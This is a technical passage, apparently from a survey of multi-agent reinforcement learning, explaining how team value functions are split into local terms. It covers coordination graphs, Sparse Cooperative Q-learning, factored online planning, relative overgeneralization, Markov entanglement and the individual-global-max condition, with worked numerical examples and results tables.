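Here $R^t$ is the list of all the agents' rewards at step $t$. The matrix $\Gamma$ divides each agent's reward evenly among the agents that directly influence it, including itself, and multiplies the result by $\gamma$. If the team's reward is the average of the agents' rewards, the average of the components is exactly the team's discounted value. The division also keeps the components finite. If each agent instead received full credit for every reward it could have influenced, the number of rewards credited to it could grow exponentially with time. Rashwan and colleagues show that the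 sum of these rewards can diverge on large graphs.

Rashwan and colleagues tested their method on a simulated team of firefighters, using five versions of a learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The versions differed only in the value estimate they used to judge actions. With diffusion values, the average fire level was 2.64, the lowest of the five. It was 2.71 when each agent's estimate covered the full rewards of its direct neighborhood, 2.96 with its own rewards only, 2.98 with the team's reward, and 3.01 with no value estimate. The estimate based on the team's reward was no better than the one based on each agent's own rewards, probably because any single agent has little effect on a large team's total. Diffusion also weakens the signal from distant agents, which Rashwan and colleagues acknowledge can hurt performance in tasks that need coordination over long distances.

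### Sparse Cooperative Q-learning

Kok and Vlassis also let each function learn from local rewards, but they kept functions of several agents' actions and the joint maximization. They called the method Sparse Cooperative Q-learning. Once elimination or max-plus has found the best joint action $a^*$ for the next state, the value of that state is a sum of local contributions, so the team's temporal-difference error splits into one part per agent:

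$$Q_i(x_i,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(x_i,a_i) + \alpha\big[R_i + \gamma\,Q_i(x'_i,a^*_i) - Q_i(x_i,a_i)\big]$$

As before, $a_i$ contains the actions of all the agents in the function's scope.

In the four-agent example, the team took the joint action (0,0,1,1), with local values of 2, 4, 3 and 1, and received a reward of 3. Suppose agent 1 earned all of it and the tables are the same in the next state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, agent 1's error is $3 + 0.9 \times 2 - 2 = 2.8$, and the other three agents' errors are −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The errors still add up to the team's error of 2, but now only agent 1's value rises. With a step size of 0.05, the team's estimate rises by 0.1, a twentieth of the error, whereas the shared-error update raised it by 0.4. A step size that is safe for one agent therefore doesn't become too large when the team grows.

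Local rewards also carry information that is lost in the total. If one agent receives a reward of 10 and another receives -10, the total is zero, and a team whose estimates are also zero learns nothing from the shared error. Both agents would learn if each used its own error, but the environment would then have to provide each agent's reward, not just the total.

In this agent-based version, each function depends on an agent's own action and those of all its neighbors. With four actions per agent and $k$ neighbors, its table has $4^{k+1}$ entries. The edge-based version instead has one function for each pair of connected agents:

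$$Q(x,a) = \sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij}(x_{ij},a_i,a_j)$$

Each table then has 16 entries, no matter how many neighbors the agents have. On random graphs of twelve agents, the agent-based version needed on average 528 values for the sparsest graphs and 33,792 for the densest. The edge-based version needed 152 for the sparsest and 440 for the densest.

The difficulty is that rewards belong to agents while the functions belong to edges. Kok and Vlassis tried two ways of dividing them. In the edge update, each agent splits its reward evenly over its edges, and each edge learns from its own error:

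$$Q_{ij} \leftarrow Q_{ij} + \alpha\left[\frac{R_i}{|\Gamma(i)|} + \frac{R_j}{|\Gamma(j)|} + \gamma\,Q_{ij}(x'_{ij},a^*_i,a^*_j) - Q_{ij}\right]$$

In the agent update, each agent first adds up half the value of each of its edges, $Q_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \in \Gamma(i)} Q_{ij}$. It computes its error from this total and then splits the error over its edges:

$$Q_{ij} \leftarrow Q_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{k \in \{i,j\}} \frac{R_k + \gamma\,Q_k(x'_k,a^*_k) - Q_k(x_k,a_k)}{|\Gamma(k)|}$$

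The order affects how much reward each edge is credited with. Suppose an agent has two neighbors and earns 8 from working with the first and nothing from working with the second. The edge update credits each edge with 4. The agent update compares 8 with the agent's total, so it has no error to correct once the edge to the first neighbor accounts for the whole reward.

Kok and Vlassis compared these methods on the twelve-agent problem in which the shared-error update had done about as well as acting at random. Each agent's reward is a sum of payoffs from its pairs. For each pair, one combination of actions usually pays best, but if only one agent takes its action from that combination, the pair earns nothing. The agent-based version earned 100% of the optimum on the sparsest graphs and 99.8% on slightly denser ones. They didn't run it on graphs with more than three neighbors per agent because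 it would have taken more than a day.

The edge-based version ran on all the graphs. With elimination, the agent update earned 99.2% on the sparsest graphs and 97.7% on the densest, while the edge update fell from 98.4% to 92.6%. This is expected from how they divide rewards, since an agent with more neighbors has more edges to which credit can be wrongly assigned. Replacing elimination with anytime max-plus lowered the results by at most about one percentage point. Independent learners earned 87% to 84%, less than the 93% to 91% earned by a baseline that tried random joint actions and remembered the best one. On the densest graphs, the edge update did only slightly better than this baseline.

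### A sensor network with delayed rewards

The twelve-agent problem has only one state, so it doesn't test how the methods pass value from one state to the next. Kok and Vlassis tested this with eight sensors in two rows of four. Three cells lie between the rows, each surrounded by four sensors, and two targets move among the cells. At each step, a sensor can do nothing or focus on the cell to its left or right, which gives it a reward of −1. At least three sensors have to focus on a target to hit it. The third hit captures the target, and three of the sensors receive a reward of 10 each. At best, the team captures both targets in three steps, for a total reward of 60 − 18 = 42.

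The table gives averages over the last 100 of 10,000 episodes, across ten runs. All the methods still took exploratory actions, and so did the optimal policy they were compared with. The Sparse Cooperative Q-learning results are for elimination.

| Method | Table entries per state | Reward | Steps to capture both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | – | 38.5 | 3.8 |
| Edge-based, edge update | 144 | 28.9 | 8.1 |
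| Edge-based, agent update | 144 | 25.8 | 8.4 |
| Agent-based | 3,240 | 24.8 | 6.4 |
| One table of joint actions | 6,561 | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| Distributed value functions | 24 | 17.0 | 22.4 |
| Independent learners | 24 | 6.0 | 31.1 |

Independent learners and distributed value functions use equally small tables, so the gap of 11 between them comes from sharing value estimates. But neither settled on a stable policy, because a sensor that learns values only for its own actions can't learn to focus only when two others do.

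The edge-based functions can't fully represent a hit by three sensors either, but they earned the most reward. The agent-based version captured the targets faster but wasted reward on unnecessary focusing. A sensor in the middle has five neighbors, so its table has 729 entries per state, and 10,000 episodes were too few to learn which sensors could have stayed idle. The table of joint actions had the same problem, but worse. With limited experience, a less accurate form can produce a better policy because it has fewer numbers to learn. The edge update also beat the agent update in this experiment, the reverse of the earlier result. Kok and Vlassis conclude that the better choice depends on the problem.

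The experiment says nothing about the shared-error update. They left it out because they expected its values to blow up again.

### Why the terms must agree on the next action

Sparse Cooperative Q-learning evaluates every local function at the joint action $a^*$, even where another action would give that function a higher value. Russell and Zimdars showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003) that letting each function use its own maximum, as in ordinary Q-learning, leads to suboptimal behavior. In their setup, several learners each have their own reward function, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the largest sum of their Q-values.

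If two terms depend on the same action, their separate values can add up to more than any policy can earn. For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the first term give a reward of 1 whenever the action is left and the second a reward of 1 whenever it is right. If we value each term as if its own rewarded action will always be chosen, each is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and their sum is 20. But every action earns exactly 1 in total, so no policy can earn more than 10.

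The error comes from replacing the maximum of a sum with the sum of the maxima, which is never smaller. The two are equal if no two terms share an action, as in distributed value functions, but terms in a coordination graph share actions. In the four-agent example, the largest entries of the four tables add up to 12, while the best joint action is worth 10.

In the left-right example, the overestimate does no harm because it affects both actions equally. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) give a harmful example in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can pursue one of two goals or stay where it is. Reaching either goal earns 1 and ends the episode. The value of staying is calculated as if the agent will reach the first goal at the next step for the first term, and the second goal for the second term, so staying appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Pursuing a goal is worth 1.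 The agent therefore stays, faces the same choice again, and never earns anything. Laroche and colleagues call such states attractors and prove that they can't occur if, for every term, no action is worse than losing a turn. Most problems don't meet this condition. In a maze, for example, a step toward one goal is often a step away from another.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) reports similar behavior in a small grid world with separate terms for gold, treasure, cliffs and monsters. An agent trained with separate maxima reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the gold term still included gold that the agent could go back for. Agents trained with either of two methods that evaluate all the terms at the same next action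 learned the optimal policy.

One of these ways is to use the action that the agent takes next, as in the Sarsa algorithm. Russell and Zimdars report that the arbitrator's policy is then globally optimal. The drawback is that the learned values include the reward lost to exploratory actions. The other way, which Kok and Vlassis introduced in 2004, is to use the action that maximizes the sum. In the left-right example, if the arbitrator breaks ties in favor of left, the first term is 10 for going left now and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going right. The second term is 0 for left and 1 for right. Both actions then correctly total 10.

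Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, this second method converges both to the optimal total and to the correct value of each term. The total follows ordinary Q-learning, so existing proofs cover it. Convergence of the individual terms is harder to prove because the policy they evaluate keeps changing early in learning. The proof applies to terms with a full table of states and actions. If each term depends on only part of the state, the jointly chosen action may depend on variables that the term leaves out, and Laroche and colleagues point out that convergence is then not guaranteed.

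### Local averages of the team's value

So far the local functions have been parts of the team's value, so their sum is an estimate of the whole. Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, instead let every local function predict the whole value. For a small group of agents $e$ and their actions $a_e$, it is a conditional average:

$$\hat{Q}_e(a_e) = E\big[Q(a) \mid a_e\big]$$

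Each local prediction is called an expert. The team picks the joint action that maximizes a weighted sum of the experts, $\sum_e \alpha_e \hat{Q}_e(a_e)$. Variable elimination can still find this action because each expert covers only a few agents.

They developed this for teams that can't observe the state directly but share all their observations. Such a team can plan by simulation. It draws a possible current state, simulates a sequence of joint actions and observations, and records the total reward at each point in a growing tree of possible histories. The usual method, published by David Silver and Joel Veness in 2010, keeps an average for every joint action at each node, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. With ten agents and three actions each, that is 59,049 averages per node. Experts for the nine neighboring pairs in a line of ten agents need only 81, and every simulation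 that passes through a node updates nine of them. Each expert also counts how often its agents have tried each combination, so it can have its own exploration bonus:

$$U_e(h,a_e) = \hat{Q}_e(h,a_e) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_h+1)}{n_{a_e}}}$$

Here $N_h$ counts the visits to history $h$, $n_{a_e}$ counts how often the group has tried $a_e$ there, and $c$ sets the strength of exploration.

The experts can estimate values poorly and still rank joint actions correctly. In the four-agent example, if the simulations try all sixteen joint actions equally often, the mean of the four experts is about 6.4 for the best joint action and 5.9 for its rival. The true values of these actions are 10 and 9. The estimates are too low because the experts' averages include the other agents' poor choices.

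This can fail when groups overlap. Suppose agent 2 shares one payoff function with agent 1 and another with agent 3. If agent 2 chooses 0, each neighbor adds 5 by also choosing 0 and loses 5 by choosing 1. If agent 2 chooses 1, each pair earns 3 whatever the neighbor does. The best joint action is for all three to choose 0, which earns 10. But if the simulations use uniformly random actions, the expert for agents 1 and 2 gives the combination (0,0) a value of only 5, because agent 3's contribution averages zero. The expert for agents 2 and 3 does the same, so the two values sum to 10. If agent 2 chooses 1, each expert predicts 6, for a sum of 12. Agent 2 therefore chooses 1, and the team earns 6. Fitting a sum of pair functions to the same simulations would recover the payoffs exactly and identify the joint action that earns 10.

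In general, the sum of the experts counts each group's own contribution once and adds the average contributions of all the other groups. If the groups don't overlap and the simulations choose each group's actions independently, those averages are the same for every joint action, and Amato and Oliehoek prove that the experts then identify the best joint action. For overlapping groups, they prove a bound on the loss if the shared agents' actions have little effect on the other groups' payoffs. The tree search doesn't sample uniformly, however. It returns to good combinations more often, which changes the averages and may correct or reinforce a mistake like the one above.

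The factored statistics version keeps one tree of joint histories and uses experts for the actions. The factored trees version also gives each group its own tree, which contains only that group's actions and observations. Simulations revisit the same nodes much more often this way, but a group's own history may leave out information it needs, and the values may diverge. In a firefighting problem with four agents, the ordinary planner did poorly with few simulations and best with many. Factored trees found a good policy quickly and then stopped improving, while factored statistics nearly caught up with the ordinary planner. With ten agents, the ordinary planner was only slightly better than random, and both factored versions did much better. On a sensor grid, factored trees settled on a poor policy because each group's history lacked the target's earlier positions.

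Galesloot, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs*, extended the method to firefighting teams of 64. They gave all the experts equal weights that add up to 1 and changed how the team tracks the hidden state. The earlier planner kept a sample of possible states and discarded those whose simulated observations didn't exactly match the real ones, but almost none match when there are many agents. Galesloot and colleagues instead weighted each sampled state by how probable it makes the real observations, which improved the factored-statistics planner on all three of their test problems.

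In two of these problems the agents move around, so no fixed sparse graph describes who needs to coordinate with whom. Galesloot and colleagues connected the agents in an arbitrary graph, either a line or pairs. Planning with the joint value worked better than planning with this graph when there were few agents, but worse when there were many, even though the graph left out pairs of agents that should have coordinated.

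## When a sum of local terms is accurate

A sum of local terms can leave out real interactions and still help a large team choose well, but in some problems, leaving out a single interaction makes the team choose the worst possible joint action. The result depends on the rewards, on how the agents influence each other over time, and on what the team uses the sum for.

### Wrong values and wrong choices

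Let $\hat{Q}(a)$ be a sum of local terms that approximates $Q(a)$ in some state. It can be wrong about the value of a joint action, and it can lead the team to the wrong choice, because the joint action $\hat{a}$ that maximizes $\hat{Q}$ may differ from the joint action $a^*$ that maximizes $Q$. Small errors in the values guarantee a small loss from the choice. If $\hat{Q}$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, then

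$$Q(a^*) \le \hat{Q}(a^*) + \varepsilon \le \hat{Q}(\hat{a}) + \varepsilon \le Q(\hat{a}) + 2\varepsilon$$

so the team loses at most $2\varepsilon$.

A sum of local terms can have large errors in its values and still lead the agents to a best joint action. In any given state of a team problem, one term per agent is enough for this. If each agent's term is 1 for its own part of a best joint action and 0 for anything else, the sum is largest at that joint action, even though its values don't estimate the return.

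If a team with a simple sum chooses badly in a single state, the form of the sum is only part of the reason. The team fits the sum to the rewards it observes, and the closest fit to the values may rank the joint actions wrongly. In problems with many steps, errors in the values also matter because a learner uses its estimate for the next state to compute the target for the current one.

### A bonus that an additive sum can't represent

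*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team's reward is 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Equivalently, each choice of A subtracts 12 from the reward, and the team receives a bonus of 32 if both agents choose A.

Suppose the team approximates the payoff by $u_1(a_1) + u_2(a_2)$ and tries all nine joint actions equally often. The sum with the smallest squared error adds the average payoffs of the two agents' actions and subtracts the overall average. The average payoff is −5.33 for A, −4 for B and C, and −4.44 overall. The fitted value when both agents choose A is therefore −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22.

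| Agents that choose A | Joint actions | Payoff | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 8 | −6.22 |
| One | 4 | −12 | −4.89 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | −3.56 |

The best joint action comes last. Each agent prefers B or C, so the team earns 0 instead of 8.

This failure is called relative overgeneralization. An agent avoids the action needed for the best joint outcome because that action does badly on average over its partners' actions. If the other agent chooses A with probability $p$, choosing A earns $32p - 12$ more on average than choosing B, so A is better only if $p$ is above 3/8. A partner that acts at random chooses A one time in three, just below the threshold. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a threshold of 2/5 for a similar game, in which success earns 3 and a lone attempt earns $-6$.

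More experience can make the problem worse. Once both agents prefer B or C, they choose A only when they explore, so $p$ falls and A's estimated value drops further. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two independent learners in the Climb Game, where the best outcome also requires both to choose A. They first settle on C because it has the highest average reward. One then switches to B and the other follows. They stay there because they would have to switch to A together to do better.

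Agents can fall into this trap even when they know the values exactly. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents earn 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing otherwise. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its probability of choosing $a$ to increase the expected reward. If both probabilities start below 1/3, the agents end up choosing $b$. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) reports the same failure for policy gradient methods in games with continuous actions.

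Agents can therefore fall into the trap either because a sum is too simple to represent the bonus or because they improve their actions one at a time. In the game of Son and colleagues, a coordination graph removes both causes, because a single pair function holds all nine payoffs and variable elimination compares joint actions.

### When pairs are not enough

Sums of pair functions can also fail. Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if the number of 1s is even and −1 if it is odd. If the team tries all eight joint actions equally often, the average payoff is zero for every choice of actions by a pair, because one action of the third agent gives 1 and the other gives −1. The best sum of pair functions is then zero everywhere, which gives the team no reason to prefer any joint action. With more agents, the same problem occurs even if each term depends on all but one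 of the actions.

*Action-Graph Policies* proves that no sum of pair functions can represent such a payoff, however the team weights its samples. The proof adds up the payoffs of the eight joint actions, with a minus sign for those that have an odd number of 1s. A function of only two agents' actions counts twice for each combination, once with each sign, so it cancels. The total must therefore be zero for any sum of pair functions. For the payoffs in the proof, which are 1 for even and 0 for odd, the total is 4. (The printed proof has −2 because of a slip in the signs, but any total other than zero leads to the same conclusion.)

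Parity is an extreme case, because any single agent can always reverse the outcome. In a more ordinary task, a team of five drones earns 1 when exactly two climb to relay signals and 0 otherwise. No sum of pair functions matches these payoffs either. But if $k$ is the number of drones that climb, the function $-(k-2)^2$ expands into terms for single drones and pairs, and it is highest exactly when two climb. Maximizing a pairwise sum can therefore give the right joint action here even though the sum's values are wrong, but a learner that fits the payoffs may not find such a sum.

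### An early test on six-agent games

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well small neural networks learn such sums. Their games have six agents and a single decision:

- In the dispersion game, agents choose between two actions and earn the size of the smaller group.
- In the Platonia dilemma, they earn 6 if exactly one of them sends a telegram and nothing otherwise.
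- Their Climb Game pays 6 if all agents choose the first of three actions, 0 if only some do, and 3 if none does.
- The penalty game pays 6 if all choose the first action or all choose the third, and 3 if all choose the second. Mixing the first and third costs 6 unless someone chooses the second, in which case the payoff is 0.
- In Aloha, six islands on a grid decide whether to transmit. A transmission earns 2 if no neighbor transmits and costs 1 if one does.
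- In a firefighting game, each agent can fight a fire at one of two houses, and some houses are within reach of two agents.

They compared four ways of dividing the team: one term per agent, a random partition into groups, six random groups that may overlap, and every possible group. Groups had two or three members. They trained each division with two rules, the shared error of Guestrin and colleagues and an expert rule in which each term predicts the whole reward, as in Amato and Oliehoek's planner. The baseline was a network with one output per joint action. Each network trained on 100,000 random joint actions, and the results below are averages over ten runs. Only the last column uses the expert rule.

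| Game | Best reward | Loss, joint network | Loss, one term per agent | Loss, all pairs | Loss, all triples | Loss, all pairs as experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 3 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Platonia | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Climb | 6 | 2.7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty | 6 | 0.9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Aloha | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The firefighting game suits local terms best. Over all patterns of fires, it has 8,192 values to learn and 779 optimal joint actions. With the shared error, a sum with a term for every pair or every triple of agents found all 779 and reproduced the rewards almost exactly. A sum with one term per agent found 700. The joint network found only 656 because it had to learn every value separately.

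In the dispersion game, average error was a poor guide to how well a model chose joint actions. The model with all pairs, trained as experts, had a mean squared error of 0.55 but ranked all 64 joint actions correctly. The model with three random pairs, trained with the shared error, had a slightly smaller error of 0.52 but found only 8 of the 20 optimal joint actions.

In the Platonia dilemma, every division chose the joint action in which nobody sends a telegram. With pair functions, the best fit is a quadratic curve in the number of senders, $k$, because the agents are interchangeable. Between two and four agents send in 50 of the 64 joint actions, so these mostly determine the curve. It rises as $k$ falls from two to zero, giving a value of 3 when one agent sends and 5.6 when nobody does, while the true payoffs are 6 and 0. Pair functions can represent the right choice, because $-(k-1)^2$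 is also a sum of pair functions and is highest when exactly one agent sends. The failure therefore comes from fitting values to random samples.

Pairs seem to do better than triples in the Climb Game, although triples had the smaller mean squared error, 0.17 compared with 0.25. Triples gave the best joint action a value of about −2.4 instead of 6, but this is only one of 729 joint actions, so even a large error there adds little to the average. The success of pairs is partly luck. The quadratic curve has to be high when no agent chooses the first action and low when a few do, so it bends upward and is high again when all six choose it. The same calculation as for Platonia shows that pairs would rank this joint action first even if its reward were zero. The result therefore isn't good evidence that pair functions overcome relative overgeneralization.

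Castellini and colleagues point out that weaknesses in one-step games carry over to longer problems, while good performance may not.

### Markov entanglement: when one term per agent is exact

Over many steps, a sum can also fail because one agent's state affects another's future, even if each agent has its own reward. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen and Peng, 2025) gives an exact condition for when a sum with one term per agent is accurate.

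They consider two agents, A and B, that follow a fixed policy, which may coordinate them in any way. Each agent has its own state and action and a reward that depends only on these, and the team's reward is the sum. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each next combination of states and actions, given the current one. These probabilities form a matrix $P$. The agents are separable if

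$$P = \sum_j x_j\, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1$$

Each $P_A^{(j)}$ or $P_B^{(j)}$ is a transition matrix for one agent, and $\otimes$ multiplies their probabilities as if the agents moved independently. If $P$ can't be written this way, the agents are entangled. The name comes from quantum physics, where the definition for two particles has the same form but doesn't allow negative weights $x_j$.

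The condition requires that the probabilities for each agent's next step depend only on that agent's current state and action. The two agents' next steps may still be correlated.

Chen and Peng illustrate this with a ride-hailing service that assigns each order to one of two drivers at random. One driver is active exactly when the other is idle, so their actions are completely dependent. But driver A has a probability of 1/2 of getting the next order wherever driver B is. If $P_A^1$ describes how driver A moves when active and $P_A^0$ when idle, then

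$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\, P_A^0 \otimes P_B^1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P_A^1 \otimes P_B^0$$

and the drivers are separable. If the service sent the closer driver instead, A's chance of getting the order would depend on B's position, and the drivers would be entangled.

The theorem shows that if the agents are separable, the Q-function of their policy is exactly $Q_A(s_A,a_A) + Q_B(s_B,a_B)$. Conversely, if the discount factor is positive and the Q-function splits in this way for every possible pair of local rewards, with each agent's term depending only on its own reward, then the agents are separable.

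To prove the first direction, consider only agent A's rewards, written as a column $r_A$. As a function of both agents' states and actions, they are $r_A \otimes e$, where $e$ is a column of ones. One step of the process turns this into

$$\big(P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}\big)(r_A \otimes e) = \big(P_A^{(j)} r_A\big) \otimes \big(P_B^{(j)} e\big) = \big(P_A^{(j)} r_A\big) \otimes e$$

because the probabilities in each row of $P_B^{(j)}$ add up to 1. Agent B has dropped out, and the same happens at every later step. Adding up the discounted steps therefore gives a function of A's state and action alone. Agent A can learn this function by ordinary temporal-difference learning from its own experience, without observing B.

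For the other direction, Chen and Peng show that if the agents are entangled, there is a reward $r_B$ for one of them, say B, whose value depends on A's state or action. If A's reward is zero and the Q-function splits, A's term must contain this dependence. Reversing the sign of $r_B$ must also reverse the sign of the dependence, but A's term can't change because A's reward is still zero, which is a contradiction. The harder part of the proof is showing that entanglement in a single step can't cancel out over the discounted sum of all steps.

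The requirement that the split hold for every reward is necessary, because a team that never earns anything has a Q-function of zero however entangled its agents are. The requirement that each term depend only on its own agent's reward matters more in practice. An example in Chen and Peng's appendix has this structure: machine B works at the next step with probability 0.9 if machine A works now and 0.1 if it doesn't, regardless of B's own condition. Machine A's next condition is a coin flip, and only B earns a reward, 1 per step while it works. The machines are entangled, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ a working machine A always adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the expected future reward, so one term per machine is exact. Agent A can't learn its term from its own reward, which is always zero, but the shared-error update could learn it, because it trains both terms on the team's reward. Entanglement therefore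 doesn't rule out an exact sum for terms that agents learn together.

#### Measuring how far a sum is off

Most teams are entangled to some degree. For agent A, Chen and Peng measure this by how well A's own state and action predict its next step. They compare the true probabilities, which may depend on every agent, with the best prediction from A's own state and action. The largest difference in the probability of any event, over all states and joint actions, is the entanglement $E_A$. If no agent $i$ can earn or lose more than $r^i_{\max}$ per step, the sum of the learned terms is off by at most

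$$\frac{4\gamma\,\big(E_A\, r^A_{\max} + E_B\, r^B_{\max}\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This bound can be very loose. In the example of two machines that nobody can reboot, a working machine stays working for another step with probability 0.9 or 0.5, depending on its neighbor. The best prediction that ignores the neighbor is 0.7, so $E_A = E_B = 0.2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of up to 1 per machine, the bound is 144, but even two machines that never failed would have a total value of only 20.

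A second version replaces the largest difference with an average, weighted by how often the policy reaches each situation. The same formula then bounds the average error. Chen and Peng apply this version to restless bandits, in which $N$ identical agents each move according to their own state and action, and a fixed share of them can be active at each step. For example, a health service may be able to contact only some of its patients each day. An index policy gives each local state a priority and activates the agents with the highest priorities.

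Whether an agent becomes active depends heavily on the others' states when there are few agents, but much less when the number of agents $N$ is large. The fraction of agents in each state then hardly changes from step to step, so the priority needed to become active hardly changes either, and an agent's own state almost determines its chance of being active. The fractions fluctuate by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and Chen and Peng prove that each agent's entanglement is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$. Summing over the $N$ agents gives an average error of order $\sqrt{N}$, so the relative error shrinks as $N$ grows if the team's value grows in proportion to $N$. The proof assumes that the fractions approach the same equilibrium from any starting point, and that in this equilibrium at least one state has both active and idle agents.

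Chen and Peng see this as an explanation for the success of ride-hailing companies such as DiDi and Lyft, which add up values learned by individual drivers. The result covers the evaluation of a given policy and doesn't guarantee that a team will improve if it then chooses actions by maximizing the sum.

A team can also estimate its entanglement from experience. If each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, as in a restless bandit, the team needs to know only its policy. On each visit to a local state, it records the probability that the policy would activate the agent. It then calculates how much these probabilities differ, on average, from the single probability that best fits that state. The average difference is at most 0.02 if the probabilities range from 0.48 to 0.52, and 0.5 if they are 0 on half the visits and 1 on the other half.

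Chen and Peng tried this on a simulated restless bandit with up to 1,800 agents and four states per agent. They used only $5N$ time steps for $N$ agents, although the largest team has more than $10^{1000}$ possible states. The estimated entanglement per agent fell like $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the average error grew like $\sqrt{N}$, as predicted. A low estimate is a good reason to trust the sum, but the sum may still be accurate when the estimate is high.

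### Influence that fades with distance

In SysAdmin, a faulty machine makes its neighbors more likely to fail, so the machines' agents are entangled. But a local term can depend on a machine's neighbors as well as the machine itself. Let $Q_i$ be the expected discounted total of agent $i$'s own rewards. The sum of all the $Q_i$ is exactly the team's Q-function, but each $Q_i$ may depend on the whole network. Replacing $Q_i$ with a function of the states and actions of agents within $k$ links of agent $i$ works well if more distant agents have little influence.

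Zhang and colleagues use a definition that Qu and colleagues introduced in 2020. A network has the exponential decay property if changing the states and actions of all the agents more than $k$ links away changes $Q_i$ by at most

$$c\,\rho^{k+1}, \qquad \rho < 1$$

for every agent and every $k$. The error from ignoring distant agents then shrinks geometrically as the neighborhood grows.

Discounting alone guarantees this in many networks. If influence travels one link per time step, a change $k+1$ links away can't affect agent $i$'s reward until $k+1$ steps later, when the reward is discounted by a factor of $\gamma^{k+1}$. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) states the resulting bound, with $\rho = \gamma$ and $c = \bar{r}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar{r}$ is the largest reward an agent can receive in one step. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with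 Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rate for continuous states and actions.

The argument requires each agent to choose its action based on nearby states. If agents look at their neighbors' states, influence can travel two links per step, one through the decision and one through the environment. A team that uses variable elimination may not meet this requirement, because a change at one end of a chain can affect the action chosen at the other end within a single step.

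The guarantee from discounting is also weak. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards of at most 1, $c$ is 20, and ignoring everything beyond the immediate neighbors could change $Q_i$ by as much as 18. The neighborhood would have to extend 89 links in each direction to bring the bound down to 1% of $c$.

Zhang and colleagues study teams that maximize their average reward without discounting, so they need a stronger assumption, which they take from Qu and colleagues. For each agent $i$, we find the largest change in its next-state probabilities that a change in each neighbor's state can cause, and the largest that a change in its own state and action can cause, and add these up. If the total is at most $\rho < 1$ for every agent, the decay property holds with $c = \bar{r}/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and rewards of at most 1, ignoring agents more than three links away changes $Q_i$ by at most 0.125.

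This condition is strict, and the ring of four machines fails it even without reboots. A neighbor's failure lowers a machine's chance of working at the next step by up to 0.4, and the machine's own failure lowers it by up to 0.81, for a total of 1.21. Influence still fades in this ring, with the drop of 0.4 at the next machine shrinking to 0.14 at the one after that. The condition is sufficient for decay but not necessary, so local terms may still be accurate for a network that fails it.

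Larger neighborhoods also require much larger tables. In a ring of SysAdmin machines, a table for one machine and its immediate neighbors has 18³ = 5,832 entries. A table that extends two links on each side has 1.9 million entries, and one that extends three links has 612 million. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the tables with weighted sums of a limited number of features. Their bound on the error of each local term has one part for the ignored agents, of order $c\rho^{k+1}$, and another for what the features can't represent. Increasing $k$ reduces the first part but may increase the second, because the same number of features then has to describe more agents.

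Wang and colleagues separate the same two errors and add a third, which arises because each agent improves its policy using only the estimated values of agents within a fixed distance, although its actions can affect the rewards of agents farther away. Assuming that the agents know the local dynamics and rewards, they guarantee only that the team approaches a policy that no small change would noticeably improve. In Zhang and colleagues' example, two agents that both choose $b$ have reached such a policy, although they would earn twice as much if both chose $a$.

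## One utility per agent: value decomposition from VDN to QFIX

Variable elimination requires agents to exchange messages whenever they choose a joint action, unless each of them knows the whole relevant state. In many teams, agents can't communicate while acting and know only part of that state. Value decomposition methods train a joint Q-function for these teams in a form that lets each agent find its own part of the best joint action alone.

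### Training together, acting alone

A team often learns in a simulator, where the training program has access to the full state and every agent's observations. After training, each agent $i$ must act using only its history $h_i$, which consists of its own past observations and actions. Researchers call this arrangement centralized training with decentralized execution. The joint history $h$ contains the histories of all the agents.

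Centralized training can produce a joint Q-function $Q(h,a)$, but the agents can't use an arbitrary one. An agent can't search for the best joint action if it doesn't know what the other agents have observed. This search is also a problem during training, because each update needs the value of the best joint action at the next step.

Both problems disappear if each agent has a utility $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ such that the agents' own best actions together form a best joint action. Son and colleagues, who proposed QTRAN, named this condition individual-global-max, or IGM. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

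$$\arg\max_{a} Q(h,a) = \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1) \times \dots \times \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)$$

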